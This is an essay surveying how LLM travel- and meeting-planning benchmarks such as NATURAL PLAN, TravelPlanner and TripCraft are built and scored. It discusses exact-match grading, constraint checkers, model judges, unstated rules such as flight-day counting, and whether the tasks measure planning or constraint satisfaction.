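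Training on similar requests greatly improves small models' performance. In *HiMAP-Travel*, Bui, Li and Liu (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to act both as a coordinator, which divides up the trip, and as several planners, which work on separate days. A separate program blocked any choice that would exceed the budget or repeat a venue. The system scored 52.65%, compared with 35% for an earlier system that used the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wu and colleagues raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score from 0.1% to 62.8% by training it on successful examples and then rewarding it for passing TravelPlanner's checks.

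The trained model's largest advantage was in common sense. It met all of the unstated rules in 87.4% of its plans, compared with 19.1% for DeepSeek-v4-flash without additional methods. The gap was smaller on the stated wishes, at 66.5% to 36.4%. Some of TravelPlanner's difficulty therefore seems to come from having to know which rules its authors had in mind. *Planner-R1* (2025) shows GPT-5 plans that failed because they used the same restaurant on two dates, which many travellers would not mind. Other GPT-5 plans had faults that anyone would object to, such as invented hotels or no journey home. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people define common sense differently and that their criteria rest on their own consensus.

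### What later benchmarks changed

In *TripCraft*, Chaudhuri, Purkar and colleagues (2025) criticized TravelPlanner's data because they found that it spread accommodation from New York across 312 cities. The OSU NLP Group at Ohio State University, which hosts TravelPlanner, says it deliberately added, deleted and altered entries so that models could not rely on remembered facts. These changes protect the test but make its geography less believable.

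TripCraft has 1,000 requests for 140 American cities and adds public transport, concerts and sports events. Its flights still come from TravelPlanner's database, with new dates. Each request comes with a persona, such as an adventure seeker who likes mountains and spends little. The new rules include a gap of at least four hours between meals.

TripCraft also grades plans on five scales instead of only passing or failing them. For meals, it compares x, the time and length of a meal, with the average μ in plans written by people. Scaled so that a typical meal scores 1, the formula is

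score = exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where Σ describes how much meals vary. On three-day trips, dinner lasts 1.24 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 0.80. A dinner at the usual hour that lasts 2.04 hours would score about 0.61, if one ignores any correlation between time and length. These numbers come from plans by 25 graduate students, so the scale measures how closely a model's habits resemble theirs.

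*Can LLMs Truly Plan?* (Jung, Lim and colleagues, 2025) introduced Multi-Plan, a set of 204 travel scenarios that people wrote in Korean, English and mathematical notation. Most models planned significantly better from the mathematical version, while the choice between Korean and English hardly mattered. *NL Schedule* (Liao, Du and colleagues, 2026) covers the scheduling of several tasks at once, a common problem in industry. It contains 240 pairs of descriptions and schedules built from real-world materials. Language models had trouble extracting the procedures correctly from the text.

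### The expert work that remains

None of these benchmarks requires anyone to know PDDL, and nobody has to rewrite a task so that a particular planner can read it. The other work of a benchmark author is still there:

| Work | NATURAL PLAN | TravelPlanner |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the constraints | Lengths of stay, dated visits, direct flights, opening hours of friends and calendars | Eight common-sense and five hard constraints |
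| Writing the generator | One procedure for each of the three tasks | Random choices, which GPT-4 puts into words |
| Securing an answer | Enough constraints to leave one solution | At least one valid plan, found by a person |
| Writing the checker | Text patterns that extract dates, places and times for comparison with the reference plan | GPT-4-Turbo to extract the plan, and a script for the rules |

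Choosing constraints takes judgement about the activity and about what a program can check. *PlanningBench* (2026), a framework for generating planning tasks, includes a catalogue of general constraints, such as limits on capacity, and constraints for particular activities. Its instructions require an explicit goal that can be evaluated, not just a request for a "reasonable plan". A domain author also has to decide what counts as success when writing a PDDL goal.

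Ensuring that only one trip is possible is harder still, because someone has to check every order of the cities and reject those that break a rule. A program can do this quickly, even for ten cities, but it needs the rules about flights and flight days. Whoever writes the trip generator has to encode those rules in it, just as an expert would encode them in a PDDL domain.

In a PDDL benchmark, the planner and the validator read the same domain, so they apply the same rules. NATURAL PLAN has separate prompts, reference plans and scoring patterns, which have to be kept consistent. Its reference plans follow a rule about flight days that the prompts omit. The prompt allows six times for Harold and Patrick's meeting, but the reference plan gives only one. A PDDL validator also works for any domain, whereas each new kind of English task needs its own checker.

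People can make sure by hand that each request has a valid plan, instead of relying on a program, but this takes time. For TravelPlanner, Xie and colleagues had 20 graduate students find a valid plan for every request, which took about twelve minutes per plan, or some 245 hours in total. The researchers then reviewed every request and plan, and lowered the budgets to match the cost of the students' plans, because a generous budget would have made the task too easy. TripCraft's 1,000 requests took around 500 hours, at half an hour per plan, not counting the experts' final review. Programs generate most competition problems, so TravelPlanner's problems involve more handcrafting in this respect than the PDDL problems that Zheng and colleagues objected to.

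Later researchers avoided much of this work because Xie and colleagues had already chosen TravelPlanner's rules and built its database. Wu and colleagues generated more than 10,000 additional requests in the same style and used the database to check that each had a solution.

### Templates in a benchmark that criticises templates

Zheng and colleagues criticised earlier tests for their templates, but their own prompts are also highly repetitive. The trip prompts begin with a plan to visit some number of European cities, continue with sentences such as "You would like to visit Florence for 6 days", and end with the same request for an itinerary. The San Francisco prompts give each driving time in a separate sentence and list both directions, so a complete list for a visitor with ten friends in ten different places would have 110 entries. The models' answers must also follow a template, because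 the scoring program searches them for fixed phrases.

The second part of the criticism was that the earlier scenarios were not practical, and NATURAL PLAN does better on that point. Finding a free half hour is a far more common task than stacking blocks, and NATURAL PLAN's sentences use ordinary verbs instead of spelling out preconditions. TravelPlanner and TripCraft have more varied wording because language models wrote their requests. But the models worked from a list of randomly chosen elements, so the requests are complete in a way that real ones may not be. One TripCraft request gives the number of travellers, both cities, the exact dates and a budget of $2,100, and asks for details of sports events.

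### How people actually plan a trip

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight travellers and nine travel agents for *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* to find out how people make real plans. They identified eleven recurring activities, the first of which is stating one's wishes. Travellers often could not do this, and one said, "sometimes I don't know what I am trying to ask". Travel agents send new clients a questionnaire, but clients often leave it incomplete or ignore it.

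Many wishes arose during the planning. A traveller planning a trip to Japan saw a picture of red maple leaves and began looking for places that would still have autumn colours. A parent searched for child-friendly restaurants and rejected one after reading that it was extremely noisy. Some wishes were impossible, such as visiting the Maldives in four days, and agents had to explain why. Agents also asked about things that clients had not mentioned. One began by asking about memorable experiences on past trips, and concluded from a client's story about a dinner in Paris that food mattered to that client.

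The prompts in NATURAL PLAN start after most of the work of finding out what a traveller wants would be done. A prompt already specifies six days in Florence, for example, and its requirements are compatible, so the model has no reason to ask a question. Shah did similar preparatory work on road accidents, consulting stakeholders and manuals before he encoded anything. A benchmark author who draws cities and dates at random can skip this stage, because there is no traveller whose wishes could be misunderstood.

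Real plans also leave things undecided. One traveller deliberately chose no restaurants in advance because of long queues on an earlier trip. A TravelPlanner plan should include meals for each day, and *Planner-R1* counts missing meals among GPT-5's errors, so a plan that suited this traveller would probably fail.

The study is small, and Sun and colleagues recruited the travellers, aged 21 to 38, through their university. The travellers' complaints about AI concern Gemini and Tripadvisor as they were in the summer of 2024, so they are more likely to be out of date than what people reported about their own habits. The researchers expect their findings to apply to other open-ended planning, but not to tasks with fixed goals and fully specified conditions. Calendar scheduling is closer to the second kind, because colleagues usually already know that they need half an hour together, so it may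 be the most lifelike of NATURAL PLAN's three tasks.

Some newer benchmarks try to include the vaguer stages. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) presents TravelBench, which uses requests and preferences collected from real users. In some tasks the model has to draw out a preference through conversation, and in others it has to recognise that it cannot help. In *TREK* (2026), another travel benchmark, GPT-5.6 produced itineraries that a traveller could physically carry out in 86.3% of tasks, but met all the traveller's stated and implied needs in only 50.7%. To score a model on implied needs, the benchmark's designers first have to decide what each traveller implied.

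## How answers are checked when no formal model is published

NATURAL PLAN comes without the PDDL that a validator such as VAL needs, so researchers who use it need another way to check answers. The method they choose can change whether an answer is marked correct. In one calendar task, Harold and Patrick are both free at six different times, and the reference plan schedules their meeting for 9:30. If a model proposes noon, a program that compares the answer with the reference plan will reject it, but one that checks the meeting's length and both calendars will accept it. A language model acting as judge could do either, depending on its instructions and how well it follows them.

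Researchers have applied all three methods to NATURAL PLAN:

| Method | What it accepts | Where it fails | What people have to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Only the reference plan, in the expected wording | Rejects other valid plans | One correct answer per task |
| Constraint checker | Any plan that meets the conditions in the program | Missing or wrong conditions | The conditions for each kind of task, and a test of the program |
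| Model judge | Whatever the judging model considers right | Verdicts vary, and the judge may not understand the task | Instructions, and human gradings to compare the judge with |

### Exact match with a reference plan

Zheng and colleagues use exact match. A program first searches the model's text for fixed patterns. For trips, it looks for the word "Day" and a number, followed by "from", a city, "to" and another city. In the reference plan for Helsinki, Barcelona and Florence, this pattern finds two flights:

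- day 5, from Helsinki to Barcelona
- day 9, from Barcelona to Florence

The model's answer has to contain the same days and cities. If a single item differs, the whole trip counts as wrong.

Checking answers against a fixed text pattern takes little compute, always gives the same result for the same answer, and doesn't require anyone to write down the rules of the task. But it can reject good answers because of their wording. For example, "On day 5, take a plane to Barcelona from Helsinki" describes the right flight but doesn't match the pattern. Zheng and colleagues rely on the five solved examples in the prompt to make models copy the expected wording. *Natural Language Planning via Coding and Inference Scaling* (Amonkar, Le Bras and Zhang, 2025) reports that many models fail to do so when given only one example, and that many of the errors inspected in the meeting tasks were format errors.

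For the other two tasks, Zheng and colleagues describe similar patterns that extract dates, places and times. In the San Francisco example, the reference plan has the visitor meet John from 9:10 to 10:25, which is exactly the required 75 minutes. A strict comparison of times would reject a plan in which the visitor stays with John until 11:00, even though that plan would work equally well, since Joseph is not available until 16:15.

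### Faults in the reference answers

Exact match is fair only if each task has a single right answer. Zheng and colleagues tried to ensure this, but Amonkar and colleagues later found that not every problem has a unique solution, so they considered exact match unfair.

In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues inspected the tasks by hand because models did well on calendar tasks and badly on trip tasks. According to the May 2026 version of their paper, some calendar tasks, such as Harold and Patrick's, have several valid times but only one stored answer. The reference plans for trips count a flight day as a day in both cities, which La Malfa and colleagues call ambiguous, and unrealistic when the journey is long.

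*Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim about the trips, that there are often many valid itineraries besides the reference plan, for example with the cities in a different order. This is hard to reconcile with a result from La Malfa and colleagues, whose judge found that Google's Gemini-3-flash matched the reference plan on 98.4% of trips. Nothing marks one valid itinerary as the reference, so if alternatives were common, Gemini should have given a different one more often. Perhaps the judge counted some plans that differed from the reference as matches, or perhaps Zhang and colleagues read some conditions more loosely than Zheng and colleagues intended. Otherwise, most trips have only one solution, and the missing rule about flight days is the more serious fault.

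### GPT-5.4 and the flight-day rule

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 5.3% on the same trips. Both figures are averages over three runs of 50 problems. The two models' scores differed by no more than about ten points on calendars and meetings, so a general difference in planning ability is unlikely to explain the gap on trips.

La Malfa and colleagues attribute the low trip scores to how some models count days. They found that GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 counted a travel day only for the city of departure. They do not name GPT-5.4 here, but another result suggests that it also misread the task. In a second experiment, where GPT-5.4 wrote PDDL and a planner did the search, the two solved every problem in three of four sets from PlanBench, where the prompts state the rules, but only 3.3% of the trips. Weak search by GPT-5.4 would not explain that score, because the planner did the search.

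GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, made the same mistake in 2024. Zheng and colleagues print its answer to a request for an eight-day trip with four days in Berlin, three in Munich and three in Dubrovnik. It put Berlin on days 1 to 4, Munich on days 4 to 7 and Dubrovnik on days 7 to 10. Every stay has the right length if day 4 counts only for Berlin and day 7 only for Munich, but the trip takes ten days instead of eight.

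GPT-4o's prompt contained five solved trips in which the last day in one city was also the first day in the next, so solved examples don't guarantee that a model will pick up this rule. La Malfa and colleagues write only that the plain model received "the natural language prompt", so it is unclear whether GPT-5.4 saw any examples. Even an illustration of the answer format can reveal the rule, as in the prompts used by Amonkar and colleagues, which show Reykjavik on "Day 1-2" followed by Stockholm on "Day 2-4".

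A model can also infer the rule from the numbers. Zhang and colleagues print two pieces of reasoning by GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, about an 18-day trip to six cities. In the first, the model adds up the stays, gets 23 days, and writes "so must overlap some stays?" The researchers cut off the reasoning after 100 tokens and had the model write an itinerary from it, which met every condition. The reasoning also mentions examples, so the totals may not have been the only clue.

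The traveller must attend a show in Bucharest until day 10 and a conference in Dublin from day 10. In the second piece of reasoning, the model treats this as a conflict, and the resulting itinerary meets none of the conditions. The traveller can meet both requirements by flying from Bucharest to Dublin on day 10, because a flight day counts as a day in both cities. The only solution is to visit Tallinn, Prague, Budapest, Bucharest, Dublin and Split in that order, with five flight days.

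The counting rule therefore probably explains most of GPT-5.4's failures, but the model is still partly at fault. Stays totaling 23 days cannot fit into 18 days if each day counts for only one city, so any plan based on that reading must break another condition in the prompt. The score does not show how well GPT-5.4 would arrange the cities if the prompt stated the rule. Researchers could test this by adding one sentence about flight days and running the model again.

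### Language models as judges

La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge whether each answer corresponded to the reference plan, instead of searching for patterns. A judge model can handle unexpected wording, so an answer need not lose marks for describing a plane "to Barcelona from Helsinki". But this judge still compares answers with a single reference plan, so it will reject noon for Harold and Patrick if it follows its instructions.

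La Malfa and colleagues also tested how consistent the judge was. They had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers by GPT-5.4 three times and recorded the difference between the highest and lowest success rate:

| | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 writing PDDL for a planner |
|---|---|---|
| PlanBench: Depots | 6 points | 10 points |
| PlanBench: Logistics | 10 | 0 |
| PlanBench: Blocksworld with misleading names | 6 | 0 |
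| PlanBench: Logistics with disguised names | 7 | 0 |
| NATURAL PLAN: calendars | 5.2 | 2 |
| NATURAL PLAN: meetings | 12 | 8 |
| NATURAL PLAN: trips | 2 | 6 |

A 12-point difference is six answers out of fifty. It is three times the gap the same paper reports between the two methods on meetings, so the judge's inconsistency alone could explain that gap. On trips, the inconsistency is far too small to explain the difference between GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash.

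Four of the seven sets come from PlanBench, where a validator could have graded the plans without any such variation.

Repeated grading measures only a judge's consistency, so it would not reveal a mistake the judge makes every time. La Malfa and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini miscounts travel days and solved only 2% of the trips when it had to plan them itself. Checking an answer against a reference plan is easier than planning, because the judge only needs to compare cities and dates. Without a reference plan, GPT-5-mini would have to apply the flight-day rule itself, and it would probably reject correct itineraries. La Malfa and colleagues warn that a judge may be unable to recognise a correct solution to a task it cannot solve.

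Katz and colleagues recommend never using language models to judge answers to planning problems. They accept that such judges are now common for some question-answering tasks, but consider them unreliable for plans and recommend deterministic programs instead.

### What a constraint checker would contain

Suppose a trip of D days visits the cities c₁ to cₙ in that order, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the first and last day in city cᵢ. A checker for NATURAL PLAN's trips then has to confirm six conditions:

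- Every requested city appears exactly once.
- The trip starts on day 1 and ends on day D, so a₁ = 1 and bₙ = D.
- Each stay has the requested length, which is bᵢ − aᵢ + 1.
- The traveller arrives in the next city on the day of leaving the last one, so aᵢ₊₁ = bᵢ.
- A direct flight connects cᵢ with cᵢ₊₁.
- For a commitment in cᵢ from day p to day q, aᵢ ≤ p and q ≤ bᵢ.

The same six conditions work for all 1,600 trips. Two of them reflect decisions also made in the PDDL encoding. The fourth is the flight-day rule, and the sixth uses the stricter reading of a friend's visit.

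Such a checker would accept any valid itinerary and could report which condition an invalid one breaks. But like exact match, it would mark GPT-4o's trip to Berlin, Munich and Dubrovnik wrong, because a checker does not help a model that has not understood the flight-day rule. Dropping the fourth condition would not help either, since the trip would still be two days too long. Stating the rule in the prompt would fix this, and an author who has had to write the rule into a checker is more likely to notice that the prompt lacks it.

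For calendars, a checker would solve the problem of several valid answers. It has to confirm that the meeting has the right length, falls within working hours and overlaps no appointment. If the meeting runs from s to e and an appointment from u to v, the last condition is

e ≤ u or s ≥ v

The condition for a scheduling conflict is easy to get wrong. Amonkar and colleagues, who wrote constraints for all three tasks, give the example ¬(s ≥ 10 & e ≤ 11) for an appointment from 10:00 to 11:00, where s and e are the proposed meeting's start and end times. This excludes only meetings that fall entirely within that hour, so a meeting from 9:30 to 10:30 would pass. A sample program in the same paper has the correct condition, so the error may be in the presentation and not in the scoring. The same error in a checker would give models credit for impossible meetings.

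Checking a plan for the meeting tasks takes more than a list of conditions, because the visitor wants to see as many friends as possible. The constraint types that Amonkar and colleagues list for these tasks cover the starting point, travel times, the friends' availability and the minimum length of each meeting. In the San Francisco example, a plan to see only John would satisfy all of these, although the visitor can see two friends. The checker therefore also needs the highest possible number of friends, and someone has to write a program to find it. With ten friends, that program can try all of the about 9.9 million ways to choose whom to see and in what order.

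### The work of building and testing a checker

Amonkar and colleagues needed constraints for 300 existing tasks, 100 of each kind. They wrote the constraints for a few tasks by hand and had GPT-4.1 produce the rest in the same form. They then checked ten tasks of each kind and found no mistakes, but this is a small sample. If a quarter of the annotations of one kind were wrong, ten chosen at random would still all be correct about 6% of the time.

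More checking is justified. When the same researchers had language models solve the tasks by writing programs, they analysed failures in programs that ran and traced almost all of them to missing or wrong constraints. Katz and colleagues describe an error in another benchmark, where a language model translating PDDL into English rendered `get-pop`, an action for getting a soda, as "get population of an object".

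Zhang and colleagues tested their trip-checking program more thoroughly. Two of the researchers compared its result on each condition with their own judgment for 100 itineraries by GPT-4.1. The program was entirely right for 95 itineraries and had minor discrepancies in the other five, such as a misinterpreted constraint.

Generating tasks by program can avoid most of the annotation. The program chooses the cities, stays and dates before it writes the English, so it can store these values with each task for the checker. Someone must still write the conditions once for each kind of task, as with a PDDL domain. *Trip+* (2026), a benchmark for interactive travel planning, takes a similar approach and has a separate checking routine for each kind of hard constraint.

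People have to do much more work when they write the tasks themselves. For *WorldTravel* (2026), the task writers also wrote every reference solution by hand and reviewed it several times, partly to ensure that a program could check all the constraints. The final 150 tasks, set in five European cities, each passed three rounds of verification. To save some effort, the writers first built a few difficult scenarios and then varied details such as the travellers' ages, the budget or the type of ticket.

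A checker written for one benchmark also gets less testing than a general validator such as VAL. Katz and colleagues warn that checks built into task-specific code may not test whether a plan uses only allowed actions, and that this has happened in published work. They recommend keeping the checker separate from the system that produces the plans, and ask anyone who proposes a benchmark without an existing validator to provide a sound one.

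### Partial credit

A checker can also report the share of conditions a plan meets. Zhang and colleagues use this share as their score because they want to measure how a plan improves as a model reasons for longer. Exact match would give every imperfect plan a zero.

The share of conditions a plan meets depends on how the author divides the request. For the Florence trip, GPT-4o proposed Barcelona on days 1 to 5, Helsinki on days 5 to 10 and Florence on days 10 to 14. This plan has the right cities, total number of days and stay in Barcelona. The other two stays have the wrong length, the traveller reaches Florence a day too late to meet the friend, and the trip is impossible because there is no flight from Helsinki to Florence. If all flights together count as one condition, the plan meets three of seven, or 43%. If each flight counts separately, it meets four of eight, or 50%.

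Scores for individual conditions are therefore much higher than scores for complete plans. GPT-4o planned 3.7% of trips correctly in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, but Zhang and colleagues report that it met 55.7% of the conditions. The prompts also differed, so only part of the gap comes from the scoring.

*Trip+* averages twice. It sorts its checks of whether a trip is feasible into three groups, for the plan's structure, the evidence behind it and whether a traveller could carry it out. The feasibility score is

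F = (D₁ + D₂ + D₃) / 3

where each D is the share of checks passed in one group. A check in a small group thus counts for more than one in a large group, although a closed museum and a missing train may spoil the day equally.

### The dispute over underspecified tasks

All of these methods assume that an answer is either right or wrong, or at least that each condition is either met or not. Some researchers object that this is the wrong standard for language models. Katz and colleagues disagree with this objection but present it in its strongest form. People use language models in open settings, where nobody has listed the possible actions or specified exactly what each one does, and where goals may change along the way. Requiring strict validity could then penalise systems that are useful in practice and misjudge how much progress they represent.

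GPT-4 tried to correct the Florence plan by shortening Helsinki from five days to four and Florence from six to five, on the premise that the stays added up to too many days. Exact match and a constraint checker would both reject the revised plan, but a real traveller might be happy with it, or might explain that arriving in Florence on day 9 is fine.

Katz and colleagues concede that the objection is strongest when a task has no definite states, actions or goals, so that nobody can say for certain whether an answer is correct. They reply that somebody should formalise such a task first. They also warn against combining several abilities, such as understanding language, using tools and planning, in one benchmark score, because it is then unclear what a system is good or bad at. For example, GPT-5.4's score of 5.3% on trips does not distinguish misunderstanding the day count from failing to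 find a route. A checker that reports each condition could help to separate the two.

Katz and colleagues have the better argument about NATURAL PLAN. Each task has definite requirements, even though the English wording makes the task look open. Six conditions, for example, are enough to describe a valid trip. Judging these tasks loosely would gain nothing, because they lack only a published statement of the rules.

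The objection is stronger when the task is to plan a *good* holiday. *TripScore* (2025) combines rules that a program can check, such as correct departure times, with criteria such as whether the pace is suitable and the plan includes famous sights. To validate the scoring, travel professionals with at least two years of planning experience evaluated pairs of plans, with three of them independently evaluating each pair. Even a simple rule can be a matter of taste. Visiting the same attraction twice counts against a plan's quality in *TripScore* but makes the whole plan fail in TravelPlanner.

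Formalising such preferences makes them checkable but can also change them. *WorldTravel* turns practical difficulties into fixed constraints by design. For example, it treats a place with many stairs and no elevator as unsuitable for seniors and children. A program can check this easily, but a plan that takes a fit 70-year-old up a cathedral tower would lose marks even if the traveller wanted that part of the trip most.

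## What the scores measure

A high score on NATURAL PLAN may not show that a model can plan, even if the checker grades every answer accurately. In classical planning, the solver has to find a sequence of actions, each of which changes what is possible next. The benchmark's calendar tasks have no such sequence, though its trip and meeting tasks have some of these features.

### A calendar task as a constraint satisfaction problem

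Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025), in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, describe all three kinds of task by their variables, the values these can take and the conditions they must meet. For a calendar, the variables are the start s and end e of the meeting, with the possible values

{(s, e) : s, e ∈ [9, 17], e > s}

The conditions are the length of the meeting and the hours when somebody is busy. One sample problem asks for the earliest one-hour meeting between 9:00 and 17:00 when 9:00 to 10:00 is unavailable. A constraint solver needs only this:

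minimise s, subject to s ≥ 9, s + 1 ≤ 17, and (s + 1 ≤ 9 or s ≥ 10)

The answer is s = 10, and finding it doesn't change anyone's calendar. An expert could write the task in PDDL with a single action, `book`, whose precondition contains all the conditions, but every plan would then have one step.

Calendar tasks also have very few possibilities to try. Appointments begin and end on the hour or half-hour, so a half-hour meeting has only 16 slots to check per day. Inviting more people rules out slots without adding any, and a task with five possible days has only 80. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* left out the calendar tasks because a program can solve them by enumeration.

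### Order and state in trips and meetings

The order of cities in a trip matters because the traveller can only fly between connected cities, but the solver doesn't have to choose the cities in that order. Amonkar and colleagues treat a trip as a choice of city for each day, so the solver can start with any day. In the trip to Helsinki, Barcelona and Florence, it is easiest to start by assigning Florence to days 9 to 14, although the traveller goes there last. Nothing the traveller does in Helsinki can change the available flights or the date of the friend's visit.

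The length of the plan is also known in advance, since a trip to n cities has n stays and n − 1 flights. Any planning task with a fixed number of steps can become a constraint problem with a set of variables for each step. Katz and colleagues describe SAT-plan, a 1996 method that turns a task into a logical formula for plans of a given length and increases the length until the formula has a solution. Planning problems and constraint problems therefore overlap. Planning is harder in general because nobody knows beforehand how many steps a plan needs, and the number can grow exponentially with the size of the task.

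The meeting tasks depend more on state. After each meeting the visitor is in a new place at a later time, which limits whom they can still reach. In some tasks this leaves little to decide. For example, in a task that Amonkar and colleagues print, Melissa is available until 13:30, Anthony from 13:15 to 14:30 and Rebecca from 19:30. The visitor can meet all three, but only in that order. The earlier example with John, Joseph and Andrew requires a choice, because the visitor cannot meet both Joseph and Andrew.

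Still, a meeting only uses up time and changes the visitor's location. No meeting cancels an earlier one, so the visitor never has to undo anything. In Blocksworld, a move can cover a block the solver needs later or destroy part of the goal that was already in place.

### Whether this counts as planning

La Malfa and colleagues argue that the three tasks are "more akin to constraint satisfaction problems" and so test different abilities from PlanBench. As evidence, they cite their experiment in which the model writes PDDL for a planner. This raised GPT-5.4's scores steeply on PlanBench but hardly changed them on the calendar and meeting tasks.

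La Malfa and colleagues' results for other models fit this argument less well. With GPT-5-mini, the planner raised the score on meetings from 24% to 53.3%. It also raised Gemini-2.5-flash's score from 5.2% to 53.3% on Childsnack, a sandwich-serving domain that they consider closer to constraint satisfaction. The structure of the tasks is better evidence for their view than the effect of adding a planner.

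Katz and colleagues advise using constraint solvers for comparison on puzzles like Sudoku, and their advice applies to calendar tasks too. A solver would find a correct time in every task almost instantly once somebody had entered the appointments. This would show that search is not what makes the tasks difficult for a language model.

One reply is that much everyday planning is constraint satisfaction. Amonkar and colleagues write that constraint satisfaction problems underlie many real-world planning and scheduling systems. People who arrange a meeting or fit five cities into a two-week trip are planning in the ordinary sense of the word. Someone choosing an assistant for such jobs would learn more from its NATURAL PLAN score than from its Blocksworld score.

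This is a good reason to have the benchmark, but it doesn't make the scores evidence about planning in general. Some everyday planning, such as renovating a flat while living in it, does depend on what each step changes. A model that reliably finds free half-hours may still fail at a job with fifty dependent steps.

### Recent scores on calendars and meetings

La Malfa and colleagues tested recent models on 50 problems of each kind. The scores for GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash are averages over three runs:

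| | Calendars | Meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Best score in 2024 | 48.9% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.9% | 85.3% |
| Gemini-3-flash | 93.0% | 84.4% |

The 2024 scores come from Zheng and colleagues, who graded answers by exact match instead of with a model judge, so the comparison is only approximate. La Malfa and colleagues call the benchmark "already saturated by the base models", meaning the models do so well on their own that a planner can add little. The obvious exception is GPT-5.4's low score on trips, which is probably due to the unstated flight-day rule.

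Faulty reference answers can keep scores below 100%. The GPT-4o-based system in *RunAgent* matched the reference plan on 81.1% of the calendar tasks. Its developers inspected the 188 answers that didn't match and found 51 correct, which raised the score to 86.2%.

However, the averages hide some hard tasks. Amonkar and colleagues, who accepted any plan that met the conditions, found that reasoning models, including GPT-5, quickly got worse on meeting tasks as the number of conditions grew, although the paper too describes calendar and meeting tasks as more saturated than trip tasks. Zheng and colleagues chose the task sizes in 2024. Researchers could use a generator to make larger tasks, as Torralba and colleagues did for old competition domains.

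The scores also cannot show which of the two strongest models is better at planning meetings. They differ by less than one point, and on 50 problems, a model with a true success rate of 85% would often score five points higher or lower by chance.

### Higher scores through search

A year before these tests, a much weaker model had reached similar or higher scores with help from a search program. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* describes how Mind Evolution, the Google DeepMind method that did so well on TravelPlanner, plans trips and meetings. Gemini 1.5 Flash first writes several plans. A program scores each one and lists its faults in words, for example that a meeting conflicts with a friend's schedule. The model then analyses these faults as a critic and writes an improved plan as an author. Better plans are more likely to be starting points for the next round. This continues until a plan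 passes or the model has written about 800.

The table shows the results on 320 trips and 500 meeting tasks:

| Method | Trips | Meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, one answer | 20.6% | 20.8% |
| Up to 800 independent answers | 77.2% | 69.4% |
| Ten answers, each revised up to 80 times | 74.4% | 62.0% |
| Mind Evolution | 96.2% | 85.0% |
| Mind Evolution, with Gemini 1.5 Pro for unsolved tasks | 100% | 98.4% |

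The first four rows use the same language model, so the 76-point gain on trips comes entirely from the search and the checking program. An ordinary user has no such program and would get the results in the first row.

The feedback can also reveal rules that the prompt leaves out. The researchers suspect that independent answers do poorly on TravelPlanner because a model can learn the benchmark's unstated rules only from feedback. Similarly, a model could learn from its rejected trip plans that a flight day counts for both cities.

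Mind Evolution still requires someone to write a checking program containing the same conditions as a formal description of the task, although the paper presents the method as a way to avoid the significant effort and expertise of formalising. For meeting tasks, this program cannot determine whether the visitor could have seen one more friend, so the search always runs to its limit. At October 2024 prices, Mind Evolution with Gemini 1.5 Flash cost about 17 cents per trip and 52 cents per meeting task, compared with a tenth of a cent or less for a single answer.

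### Several skills in one score

To solve a trip, a model has to read the prompt, infer the flight-day rule, find a route and write it in the expected form. If it succeeded at each of these four steps 95% of the time, independently, it would solve 0.95⁴, or 81%, of the trips. A model that found the route only 81% of the time but did everything else perfectly would get the same score. Katz and colleagues call this "capability entanglement" and recommend reporting results for each stage or testing variants of a task that isolate one skill.

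*Many Solutions, One Answer* reports an experiment close to such a variant. The researchers adapted 48 trips so that each had several valid itineraries, then tested six open-weight models (models with published parameters) on them. No model produced a valid itinerary until the prompt stated the scoring program's rules. Even with the rules, only three of the six qualified for the trip experiments. Missing rules can thus cause complete failure, though some models also have other difficulties with trips.

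Models can also match the reference plan for reasons unrelated to skill. In the same study, the researchers removed the request for the earliest time from 72 calendar tasks, and five of the six models still tended to choose the earliest time. The reference plan for Harold and Patrick is the earliest of their six possible times, so a model with this tendency would be marked correct.

The trip prompts also hint at the answer by listing each pair of connected cities in the order the reference itinerary visits them. In the Florence trip, a model that read the pairs as one-way flights would get the right route without looking at any dates. The original order made the three models 10 to 12 points more likely to give the reference itinerary than a random order did. The trips in this comparison had several solutions, so the effect on the original tasks may differ. Shuffling the cities within each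 pair would remove the hint.

### Eight skills graded separately

A formal model lets a benchmark test individual parts of planning. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) has ten questions on each of eight skills for each of 13 PDDL domains, 1,040 in total. Models read the questions in template English and must produce their own answers, whereas the earlier ACPBench offered choices. The table illustrates the skills with the four blocks from the first section, where D is on A, B is on C, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C, but the scores are for the full benchmark.

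| Skill | What the model must give | Example with the four blocks | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | All actions possible now | D to the table or onto B, B to the table or onto D | 25% | 44% |
| Progression | The facts an action changes | After D moves to the table: D is on the table, A is clear, D is no longer on A | 78% | 89% |
| Reachability | A fact that can never be true | A is on A | 32% | 66% |
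| Action reachability | An action that can never be possible | Moving A onto itself | 1% | 12% |
| Validation | The first impossible action in a sequence | In "D onto B, A onto B", the second | 62% | 26% |
| Justification | A plan without its unnecessary steps | Remove the first two from "B to the table, B onto C, D to the table, A onto B" | 54% | 46% |
| Landmarks | A fact that every plan must make true on the way | A is clear | 29% | 56% |
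| Next action | An action that brings the goal closer | D to the table | 55% | 80% |

Some questions have many correct answers, so the grading program sometimes has to run a planner. If a model answers that a certain fact can never be true, the program makes that fact the goal. If the planner finds a plan, the answer is wrong. To check whether a fact is a landmark, the program changes the task so that no plan may make the fact true. If the task then has no solution, the fact is a landmark. The program could not run either check on a task that exists only in English.

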